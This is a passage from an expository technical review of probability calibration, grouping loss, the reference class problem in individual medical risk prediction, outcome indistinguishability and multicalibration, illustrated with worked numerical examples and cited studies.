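Reducing grouping regret requires information beyond the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that giving a model a second input variable substantially reduced its grouping loss on artificial data.

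Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation because it doesn't retrain the model. *Grouping loss adaptative recalibration* (GLAR) takes the regions from their grouping-loss estimate and uses the outcome frequency in each region as the new score. If a region contained exactly the 200 hard cases, they would get a score of 0.54 and the hospital would defer them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also correct scores locally, but they measured the effect on calibration, not on the cost of decisions.

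If the frequencies are exact, the corrected scores are calibrated, their grouping loss is no higher than before, and decisions based on them are at least as good as those of the best score-only rule. Under the same condition, splitting the regions further cannot make these decisions worse. In real data, frequencies from small regions are noisy, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues allow at most five regions per bin and correct a bin only if its estimated grouping regret exceeds 0.02. Otherwise they use isotonic regression.

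A correction can also reduce the grouping loss without improving any decision. In the split with 180 hard cases in one region, the corrected scores would be 0.828 and 0.972. Both are above 0.8, so the hospital would still act on all 1,000 cases and the regret would still be 0.052.

### Predicting which models are worth correcting

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates on classifiers that detect hate speech. A platform that misses a hateful post damages its reputation, and one that flags a harmless post may lose content and users. The researchers combined 6 models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They then applied nine correction methods to the models:

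- five kinds of recalibration, including isotonic regression and Platt scaling;
- *fine-tuning*, which here meant retraining only the last layer of the network;
- two kinds of *stacking*, which trains a new model on the network's internal numbers together with its score;
- GLAR.

The estimated calibration regret accounted for 88% of the variation in the gains from isotonic regression (r² = 0.88). Measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) predicted these gains very poorly, as one would expect if much of the miscalibration left decisions unchanged.

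For the four methods that go beyond recalibration, the estimated grouping regret (the midpoint of its two bounds) correlated with the additional gain over isotonic regression, with an r² of about 0.5. No other measure exceeded 0.1, including the ECE, the Brier score and the AUC. For the total gain from fine-tuning, the sum of the estimated calibration and grouping regrets reached an r² of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for calibration regret alone.

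Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison. The regret estimates take the threshold into account, but a model's ECE, Brier score and AUC on a dataset are the same at all 11 thresholds, so they cannot explain why a correction helps at one threshold and not at another. Three of the datasets are also combinations of others, so the results are not fully independent. Still, a platform knows its own threshold, so a measure that uses it makes sense.

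The actual gains tended to be larger than the estimated grouping regret, which is consistent with the estimate capturing only part of the grouping loss. Among the recalibration methods, isotonic regression gave the largest gains and was at least ten times faster than the rest. Fine-tuning and stacking gained more, but the slower kind of stacking took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR took less computing time but gave smaller gains.

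Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest estimating both the regret from miscalibration and the grouping regret before choosing a correction. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, recalibration is enough. If most of it is grouping regret, the estimate can be used to judge whether fine-tuning is worth the expense. If both are small and decisions are still not good enough, the model needs more informative inputs.

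On average, the gains beyond recalibration were largest at thresholds around 0.5 and small at the extremes. High-stakes decisions may still have substantial grouping regret, because the size of the gains depends on the unit of loss. The study set the loss from wrongly flagging a harmless post at 1. At a threshold of 0.99, the loss from missing a hateful post is then only 1/99, so the same regret is 99 times larger when measured in missed hateful posts than in wrongly flagged harmless ones.

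### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, also judge probabilities by the decisions people base on them, but aim for a different guarantee. They consider a company that sells a disease-prediction model to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and table of costs. A model has *decision calibration* for a set of these tables if each hospital with a table in the set can correctly calculate the average cost of its decisions from the predicted probabilities.

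A hospital therefore knows its average cost in advance, even if it never learns what happened to some of its patients. It also cannot lower that cost by using the predictions as if it had a different cost table from the set.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either accept the model's answer or say "I don't know" at a fixed loss, which is the choice in the 1,000-case example. There the scores correctly predict an average loss of 0.1 for acting on every case. Both assurances of decision calibration hold, but the hospital's average loss is still 0.052 higher than it needs to be. For the 200 hard cases alone, the predicted loss is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.46.

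Decision calibration is more useful when there are many classes. The data needed to calibrate the whole list of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by considering only decisions with a limited number of actions. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for the division of the predictions that reveals the largest average errors, then shifts the predictions to remove those errors.

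The correction was tested on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, using a network that was about 90% accurate. In an example where a hospital chooses whether to treat, the real losses were generally much greater than the original predictions implied, but almost matched what the corrected predictions implied. Across 500 randomly generated loss tables with three actions each, the correction clearly improved the estimates of the losses but reduced the losses themselves only slightly.

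So the hospital mainly gained a more accurate budget. Zhao and colleagues state that this guarantee applies to the hospital, which treats many patients, and that the hospital can't pass it on to each patient.

### Language models that choose whether to answer

Language models can apply a threshold themselves by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold, t, in test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

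Models often keep answering even when wrong answers carry a higher penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised this penalty on two difficult benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The models still rarely abstained, and their regret rose almost steadily with the penalty. This loss is separate from calibration regret and grouping regret, because a model that doesn't act on its confidence scores can incur it even if those scores are perfect.

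*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single language model to follow different targets stated in the prompt. But a target of 0.8 there means that at least 80% of the answered questions should be right, which is still an average. A model could meet it on the 1,000 cases by answering all of them, because 90% of its answers would be right, even though only 54% of its answers on the hard cases would be.

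## Does a single case have a true probability?

Grouping loss and regret both compare a model's score with q(x), the frequency of the event among all cases with the same observable features. This frequency depends on which features are observed. In 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) cites her article as one of several public uses of the idea of individual risk. The frequency of breast cancer is much lower among all women, and it would be different again among carriers with her age and family history. She belongs to all of these groups, so it is unclear which frequency is her risk.

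Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Using the narrowest group does not solve it, because adding details shrinks the group until it contains only her, and the frequency is then 0 or 1. Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for a hypothetical value at which the frequency would settle before that point, but he finds little reason or evidence to think that such a value generally exists.

### What philosophers make of it

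Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects important versions of every major interpretation of probability, not just those that define probabilities as frequencies. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, there can be a definite probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and another given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman, but there is no further probability that belongs to John Smith alone. This makes q(x) well defined for any given x, but it doesn't settle which x a doctor should use.

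Defining a probability as a doctor's degree of belief does not help either. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain that belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that the reference class problem is not a problem. If probabilities are the predictions of models, it is unsurprising that different models give different probabilities, but a patient still has to decide which one to act on.

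Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist, but thinks forecasters can still earn trust by passing tests. The weakest test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency, and the next is ordinary calibration. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% passes both tests, but fails a third that covers only every second day. The strictest test covers every group of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information.

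Two forecasters who have the same information and pass the strictest test must agree more and more closely in the long run. In that sense, the information determines the probabilities. But a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the test never determines the probability for a particular person. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass the test, whatever the outcomes.

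A forecaster with more information will give different probabilities from one with less, and both sets of probabilities can be valid. Across all the cases that the less informed forecaster puts at 40%, the better-informed forecaster's probabilities will vary but average 40%. Overconfidence on an input is therefore relative to some body of information. In the 1,000-case example, the hard cases have a probability of 0.54 given the features that distinguish them from the easy ones. For someone who cannot observe those features, 0.9 is the right probability for all 1,000.

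### Four levels of calibration

In medical statistics, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) similarly distinguished four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | A model that passes this level but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | The 1,000 invented patients in the first section: both averages are 0.32, but the scores are too extreme |
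| Weak | In addition, the scores are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | Equal numbers of patients scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with event frequencies of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.85 |
| Moderate | Among all patients with score s, the event occurs with frequency s | The 1,000-case example |
| Strong | The score equals the event frequency for every combination of patient features | |

Statisticians check weak calibration by fitting a curve with an adjustable intercept and slope to the outcomes. In the second row, the errors of +5, −10 and +5 percentage points cancel out in both the intercept and the slope. So far, "calibration" has meant moderate calibration. Strong calibration means that s(x) = q(x).

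Van Calster and colleagues called strong calibration utopian because it requires a model that is exactly right about every feature and every interaction between features. They also worried that aiming for it would encourage needlessly complex models. Strong calibration is also nearly impossible to check. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so checking 100 cases of each would take more than 100,000 patients, even if they were evenly spread across the combinations. Thirty features give over a billion combinations.

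They recommended moderate calibration as the goal. With a moderately calibrated model, a hospital that acts on the scores does at least as well on average as one that treats everybody or nobody, because a hospital that sees the scores could still choose either of those policies.

Some people also want calibration within each demographic group, so that a score of 0.6 "means the same thing" for everybody. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this cannot tell us what the score means for an individual. If we knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up how often the outcome occurs in that class and would not need calibration's assurance. We want that assurance because we do not know the right class, but calibration does not tell us which class is right.

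### The same patient under different heart-disease models

Doctors face this problem whenever two good models disagree about a patient. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods can give the same person very different risks, and that there is no unique way to distribute risk among a population's members.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured the differences using the records of nearly 3.9 million patients in England. They started with model A, which uses the same variables as QRISK2, a model British doctors used to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They then added information step by step and compared the results for 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records had not been used to fit the models.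 The table shows the results for the women whose risk model A put at 9% to 10%.

| Model | What it adds | Middle 95% of the new risks | Ranking measure (all women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same variables as QRISK2 | | 0.86 |
| B | Variables from QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart, numbers of medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
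| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
| F | Model E, with better estimates of missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

The ranking measure is Harrell's C, the probability that the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For men, Harrell's C was 0.84 to 0.85, and the final range was 4.6% to 15.8%.

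Model A's confidence intervals did not reflect this. For these women, the intervals were narrow, running from 9.1% to 9.9% on average, because they cover only the uncertainty from having a limited sample and treat the choice of model as fixed.

The differences matter because English guidelines recommended considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10%. Model F moved 29% of the women in the 9–10% group to 10% or above, and 57% of those in the 10–11% group to below 10%.

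Part of the disagreement arises because the rate of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year during the study, so a model that ignores the date overestimates the risk of recent patients. When Pate and colleagues applied model F to patients registered in 2016, 57% of those who had been at or above the threshold fell below it, which would be about 3.8 million people in England. Patients assessed today all share the same date, so recalibration on recent data could correct much of that shift. But even without the calendar year, model C's range was 7.7% to 16.1%.

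Model F's range is about 12 points wide, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points and a variance of 0.0009. If model F's risks were correct, this variance would be roughly model A's grouping loss for these women. The irreducible loss of an event with a probability of 9.5% is about 0.086, almost a hundred times larger. Hidden differences between patients can therefore add only about 1% to the Brier score, which is why the performance measures barely moved. These differences can still change many decisions because the threshold is so close to model A's score.

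A patient's estimated risk can also depend on which doctor's practice they attend. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, studied 3.6 million patients at 392 practices, where the rate of heart disease and stroke ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 events per 100 patient-years. When they added a term for each practice to QRISK3, patients whose estimated risk had been 10% received new estimates from 7.2% to 13.7%. The measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk rose only from 0.850 to 0.852. The estimated practice effects varied far less in simulations without any real differences between practices, so chance explains little of this range.

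Two models can also disagree about a patient's risk because they predict different things, and this explains much of the apparent dispute. *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice* (Lagerweij, Moons and colleagues, 2019) applied four heart-disease models to 18,137 Dutch adults. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and more than 14% of them would qualify for preventive drugs. But one model predicts a wide range of heart and circulation problems while another predicts only deaths, and the models' recommended treatment thresholds also differ. Three of the four largely agreed on who was in the top fifth for risk.

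### 59,400 models of ovarian cancer

The models in the English studies used different information, so each could be right about its own reference class. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They kept the same six candidate predictors, including age, tumour size and a blood marker, and varied how researchers might use them.

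The researchers combined 33 ways of building a model, 6 ways of defining or completing the data, and training patients from 3 hospitals (in Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which gave 594 procedures. They ran each procedure on 100 random training samples, producing 59,400 models, and applied every model to the same 100 patients from Leuven. To study large samples, they generated artificial patients with similar properties to the real ones.

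| What varied | Training patients | Average width of the middle 95% of risks for one patient | Models that disagreed with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Only the random sample | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

The decision depended on whether the risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for referring a patient to a specialist surgeon. More data almost removed the disagreement due to sampling but left most of the disagreement from other sources. For one patient, the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from almost 0 to almost 1.

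The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, so the models generally ranked patients well. But with 10,000 training patients, the AUC of single models ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were useless for making decisions. The 39 points therefore reflect disagreement among models of unequal quality, including some that a careful hospital would reject. However, Barreñada and colleagues did not try other sets of predictors, which would probably have increased the spread.

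If the hospital and the way of measuring the six predictors are fixed, there is only one q(x) to estimate. If two models then give the same patient probabilities of 5% and 40%, at least one is wrong about that patient's group, and data could in principle show which.

### Scores that no test can refute

Even if nobody can observe q(x) for one person, we can ask whether anyone could show that the scores are wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) builds a definition on this idea. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. Either the outcomes are real, or a computer has generated them by tossing a biased coin for each patient, with the program's score as the probability of survival. The program passes if the board cannot tell the two kinds of file apart.

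More exactly, a test looks at a file and its outcome and either accepts or rejects. A model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a collection of tests if, for every test in the collection,

|P(accept, real outcome) − P(accept, simulated outcome)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In the 1,000-case example, suppose one test accepts when the case is hard and the model's answer is correct. With real outcomes, it accepts 0.2 × 0.54 = 10.8% of the time. With simulated ones, it accepts 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The model fails if ε is below 0.072. But if no test in the collection can recognize hard cases, a score of 0.9 for everybody passes.

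Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for the board:

1. It sees only the files and outcomes.
2. It also sees the score for each patient.
3. It can run the program on any patient it likes, including ones outside the sample.
4. It can read the program's code.

The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which is calibration within many chosen groups at once. At the third level, a board with limited computing power can run much stronger tests. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a plausible assumption about how hard certain computations are, that a program may have to be far more complex than the tests to pass them. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used by courts should at least be able to query the program, because a list of past predictions is not enough.

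The definition also handles outcomes that are settled but too hard to work out, like digits of pi. Suppose half of all outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no feasible computation can distinguish them. A model that always predicts 50% then passes every feasible test, even though its grouping loss is large.

However, a model can pass and still be far from the true probabilities, as Dwork and colleagues stress. The tolerance can also hide rare errors. In the earlier example with 50 overconfident answers among 10,000, a test that accepts correct answers in that group detects a difference of only 0.00145, so the model would pass with a tolerance of ε = 0.01.

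### Reconciling two models

Disagreement with a second model can show where to test the first. The improved model for the 1,000 cases gives 0.54 to the 100 hard cases it recognizes and 0.94 to the other 900. A second model could do the same but recognize the other 100 hard cases. Both would be calibrated and have the same Brier score, 0.0756, so no overall measure would favour either, but their predictions would differ by 40 percentage points on 200 cases.

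In the 100 cases where the first model gives 0.94 and the second gives 0.54, about 54 of the answers are correct, so the first model should lower its scores to 0.54. The second model should do the same in the other 100 disputed cases. The two models then agree on every case, and each has a Brier score of 0.0596.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that this works in general. The procedure collects the cases where two models' scores differ by more than some amount ε and divides them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher score. In each group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one average must differ from the observed frequency. The procedure shifts that model's scores in the group so that their average matches the frequency, then repeats with the updated models.

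To see why this has to end, let α be the share of cases in dispute. One of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases, and at least one model's average is off by ε/2 or more in that group. Shifting a model's scores by the average error lowers its Brier score by the size of the group times the square of that error, which is at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the number of such steps is limited. The amount of data needed depends on α and ε, but not on how complicated the models are or how many features they use.

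So if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, data can improve at least one of them. Roth and colleagues explain that developers still end up with many conflicting models because they usually search within one fixed type, such as small decision trees, and the improved model may not be of that type. Hospitals could apply the procedure to many of the ovarian-cancer models, but they would first have to agree on which patients to use for testing, since models reconciled on patients from Leuven might still be wrong for patients in Rome.

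Two models can agree and still be wrong. In the example, both models still give 0.94 to the 800 easy cases, where the true probability is 0.99. Recalibration would correct this, but it would not correct errors that both models share when cases with different true probabilities get the same score. If neither model had separated any hard cases from the easy ones, both would have given 0.9 to every case, and there would have been no disagreement to reconcile. In a more extreme example from Roth and colleagues, someone who sees only dates and weather cannot distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began.

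Some disagreement also remains. Suppose the models end up within 1 point of each other for 99% of people, but a man called Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise that few people are in his position, which makes it practical to send those cases to a panel of experts or to use whichever prediction favours the person. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* likewise argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

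In high-stakes cases, Kasey's situation is less worrying than that of a patient for whom both models are confidently wrong, because the models' disagreement about Kasey is a reason to defer that the other patient's predictions don't provide.

### Is benefit to the population enough?

Barreñada and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about individuals is no reason to reject a model. If using the model improves outcomes for the population, for example by being cost-effective, they consider that enough to justify basing decisions on it. They accept that two equally useful models may recommend opposite treatments for the same patient. They want doctors to tell patients about the uncertainty and to treat the score as one input to a shared decision.

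Li and colleagues hold that a model needs to give accurate predictions across different settings before doctors use it for individual decisions. They compare a model with hidden differences between practices to a blood-pressure monitor that reads too high at some times of day and too low at others. Such a monitor is unacceptable even if its average error is acceptable.

In the 1,000-case example, as before, an error counts as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of 0.2. Without the model, the hospital defers every case.

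| | Expected cost without the model | Expected cost of acting on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 800 easy cases | 160 | 8 |
| 200 hard cases | 40 | 92 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

The model halves the total harm to patients, so the hospital should use it if the standard is population benefit. But it more than doubles the harm to patients with hard cases, who would have been better off without it.

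That objection is decisive only if someone could recognize those patients. If no available information separates them from the rest, every patient faces the same prospects when the hospital decides, and using the model improves those prospects. If a routine test or a second model would separate them, the benefit to the population justifies using the model rather than none, but it does not justify treating the hard cases like the easy ones. The studies of English patients suggest that the second situation is common, because the extra variables were already in the patients' records.

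The usual advice, which Pate and colleagues also give, is to supplement the score with clinical judgement, because a doctor may know something relevant that the model does not use. But Dawid warns that practitioners are often very confident in judgements that are far from valid, and that forecasts become harder to validate as they use more detail about a person. He suggests it may be worth giving up some of that detail. For parole decisions, a law could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use, so that statisticians could check the resulting scores against outcomes. A prisoner could still appeal because the assessment had left out something important, but would have to make the case.

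## Does calibrating on many subgroups remove the problem?

A hospital that can recognize the cases a model gets wrong can require the scores to be calibrated for those cases too. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which extends this requirement to every group on a list. A model is multicalibrated for the list if, among the cases in any one group that receive score s, the outcome occurs with frequency s. The groups can overlap, so one patient might belong to dozens. The only condition is that group membership can be worked out from the input.

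The original motive for calibrating on many subgroups was fairness. Suppose the members of a poor community are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan, and a bank's algorithm gives them all the same low probability of repaying. The scores are calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members can't get a loan. If the list of subgroups also includes "members of this community with steady jobs", the algorithm has to score those people correctly as a group.

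In practice the definition needs some tolerance, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a gap of up to α at each score and exclude up to a fraction α of each group from the test. With α = 0.05, the scores of up to one in twenty members of a group can be wrong by any amount.

### Multiaccuracy

A weaker requirement, *multiaccuracy*, compares only the average score in each group with the group's outcome frequency. Suppose the 200 hard cases in the 1,000-case example are a listed group, and a model scores 100 of them at 0.99 and the other 100 at 0.09. The average score is 0.54, which matches the group's outcome frequency, so the model passes. But it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the first hundred.

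Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a compromise that combines multiaccuracy with ordinary calibration over all cases. This compromise is enough for many theoretical uses of multicalibration, but can still hide overconfidence at high scores. In this invented example, the four combinations of group and score are equally common.

| | Frequency at score 0.9 | Frequency at score 0.6 | Average score | Average frequency |
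|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Everybody else | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All cases | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model is calibrated overall and accurate on average in both groups. But when it gives members of group A a score of 0.9, it is wrong 20% of the time, twice the rate expected from that score.

### The patching algorithm

The standard way to make a model multicalibrated is to correct its scores after training. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* describes a simple version that repeats two steps:

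1. Look at every combination of a listed group and a score, and find the one where a correction would lower the Brier score most.
2. For the cases in that group with that score, replace the score with the outcome frequency among them.

Each such correction is a *patch*. If a patch changes the score for a share w of all cases from v to u, it lowers the Brier score by w(v − u)², which is the calibration loss it removes from those cases.

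Suppose some feature marks the 200 hard cases, and the list contains two groups, "marked" and "everybody".

| Patch | Score before | Score after | Fall in Brier score | New Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.0900 |
| 200 marked cases | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0259 | 0.0641 |
| 800 other cases | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.09² = 0.0065 | 0.0576 |

The second patch doesn't need a group for unmarked cases because, after the first patch, the only cases in "everybody" still scored 0.9 are the 800 easy ones. Together, the two patches remove the whole grouping loss of 0.0324 and leave only the irreducible loss. With the same costs as before, the hospital now defers the 200 hard cases, and its regret falls from 52 to 0.

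As with reconciling two models, the process has to end because the Brier score can't fall below zero. The number of corrections is easy to bound for multiaccuracy. Suppose every listed group contains at least a share γ of the cases, and the algorithm corrects a group only if its average score is off by more than α. Shifting all the group's scores by the average error then lowers the Brier score by at least γα². A model that starts by giving everybody 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so it needs at most 1/(4γα²) corrections. With γ = 1% and α = 0.05, the limit is 10,000 corrections.

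Patching does not reduce accuracy to improve fairness, at least when the frequencies are known exactly. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that patching can only lower the loss under any proper scoring rule, but it makes the model more complex. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the program keeps a list of the patches and applies them in order to each new case.

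With real data, the frequency in a patch is only an estimate. If the estimate comes from n cases with the same q, the patch improves predictions for new cases, on average, only if the old score was off by more than √(q(1 − q)/n). For 25 cases with a q of 0.9, that threshold is 6 percentage points, so correcting a smaller error would usually make predictions worse.

When the algorithm reuses the same data for each patch, some of the patterns it finds will also be due to chance. Each patch changes which cases share a score, so later comparisons depend partly on earlier results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with *differential privacy*, a technique that adds noise to each answer so that no single case has much influence on it.

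Searching the list can also take a long time. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group can be as hard as a learning problem with no known fast general method. Fast searches therefore depend on helpful structure in the groups or the data.

### What the guarantee leaves out

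A model can be multicalibrated for several groups and still be wrong where they overlap. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of 0.9, and the groups are men, women, people over 60 and people under 60. The four combinations of sex and age are equally common.

| | Over 60 | Under 60 | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Women | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both sexes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

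The frequency is 0.9 in each of the four listed groups, so the algorithm makes no patches. The model remains overconfident by 10 points on older men and younger women, because nobody listed those combinations.

A listed group may also be only a rough guide to the hard cases. Suppose the listed groups are the two halves from the earlier split, with 180 hard cases in one and 20 in the other. Patching then gives the halves scores of 0.828 and 0.972. Overconfidence falls from 36 points to 29 on the first 180 hard cases, but rises to 43 on the other 20 because their half has a higher average accuracy.

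Some groups can't be used for calibration because nobody can identify their members in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, but were given a much higher chance of rain. The forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand. For the same reason, "answers that turn out to be wrong" is not a usable group.

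Calibrating on many subgroups protects small groups less than large ones. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors* uses a common form of the tolerance, in which the mean squared gap between score and frequency within a group may be as large as α divided by the group's share of all cases. This amounts to ignoring a group if recalibrating it would lower the overall Brier score by no more than α. The table shows the error this allows when α = 0.0001.

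| Group's share of all cases | Allowed root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 |

This standard is strict for the whole population, but a group that makes up one in a thousand cases can have a typical gap of 32 points, and a group that makes up one in ten thousand has no protection.

Making every possible input its own group would protect individuals if no tolerance were allowed, because a multicalibrated model would then have to output q(x) for every input. This is the strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues called utopian. With a tolerance of this kind, the requirement has no effect, because each group is too small to count.

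Adding groups can even make the scores worse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors* gives an example with three equally common inputs. The list of groups at first contains only one, which consists of inputs 1 and 2.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean squared error against q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional probability q | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Original scores | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
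| After patching with one group | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.053 |
| After adding "everybody" to the list | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

With "everybody" on the list, the most valuable first patch raises the two scores of 0.2 to 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. Input 2 already has a score of 0.8, so all three inputs now share one score and the algorithm can no longer separate inputs 1 and 2. Patching stops there because the example uses a loose tolerance. With no tolerance, it would end at scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. These are perfectly multicalibrated for both groups, but their mean squared error is 0.167, three times that of the scores patched with one group.

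### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that a learner needs about 1/ε³ labelled cases to keep the multicalibration error below ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.01, that is a million cases instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

A rough calculation explains the cube. Suppose a model uses m evenly spaced scores. Rounding its probabilities to those scores causes errors of about 1/m. If n cases are spread evenly across the scores, each score has n/m cases, so its outcome frequency has a random error of about √(m/n). The two errors are equal when m³ = n, where both are about 1/n^(1/3). Ordinary calibration avoids this trade-off because a model can give everybody the base rate, which requires estimating only one frequency.

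It was harder to prove that no other method does better in general. The proof constructs a problem with roughly 1/ε inputs and a small collection of groups, chosen so that any model with low multicalibration error must also be close to the true probability q(x) on average. Multicalibration does protect individual cases in that problem, but only because achieving it is about as hard as learning their true probabilities.

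The amount of extra data needed depends on the number of groups. A fixed number k of groups divides the cases into at most 2ᵏ combinations, and a learner can estimate the frequency in each one, so the data needed grows only as 1/ε². This is practical for three groups, which give at most eight combinations, but 39 groups can give about 550 billion. The 1/ε³ rate applies once the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even if it grows very slowly.

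Beyond that point, adding more groups requires little extra data. The best methods known need about (1/ε + log of the number of groups)/ε² cases. At ε = 0.01, going from 100 groups to 63 million would increase the number of cases needed by about 13%.

These results also give small groups little weight, because they measure a group's error as a share of all cases. At ε = 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the cases satisfies the guarantee whatever its scores are. Checking a rare group directly is more informative but can require a very large sample. Estimating a frequency to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 400 cases from the group, so if the group makes up one in a thousand cases, it takes a random sample of up to about 400,000.

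Forecasters who make predictions one at a time face a similar limit, even if the outcomes follow no fixed pattern. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error after T predictions can be forced to reach about T^(2/3), so an average error of ε again requires about 1/ε³ predictions. Three groups are enough if membership can depend on the forecast: forecasts well above the true probability, forecasts well below it, and forecasts close to it. Straying from the true probabilities builds up errors in the first two groups, while staying close to them requires many different forecast values, and the random errors at those values add up in the third group.

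If group membership depends only on the input, calibrating on a fixed number of groups is at most a constant factor harder than ordinary calibration. With about (log T)³ groups, the T^(2/3) limit applies again.

### Scores that depend on a coin toss

Until June 2026, every method known to reach the 1/ε³ rate produced a randomized model, which picks its score partly by chance, so two patients with identical files could get different scores. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) point out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a trustworthy prediction and makes models harder to audit.

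They give an example with two equally common inputs. The outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. A randomized model gives the first input a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It gives the second input a score of 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. The outcome is 1 in exactly a third of the cases scored 1/3 and in two thirds of those scored 2/3. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, although its scores are always wrong for both inputs and can change from one run to the next.

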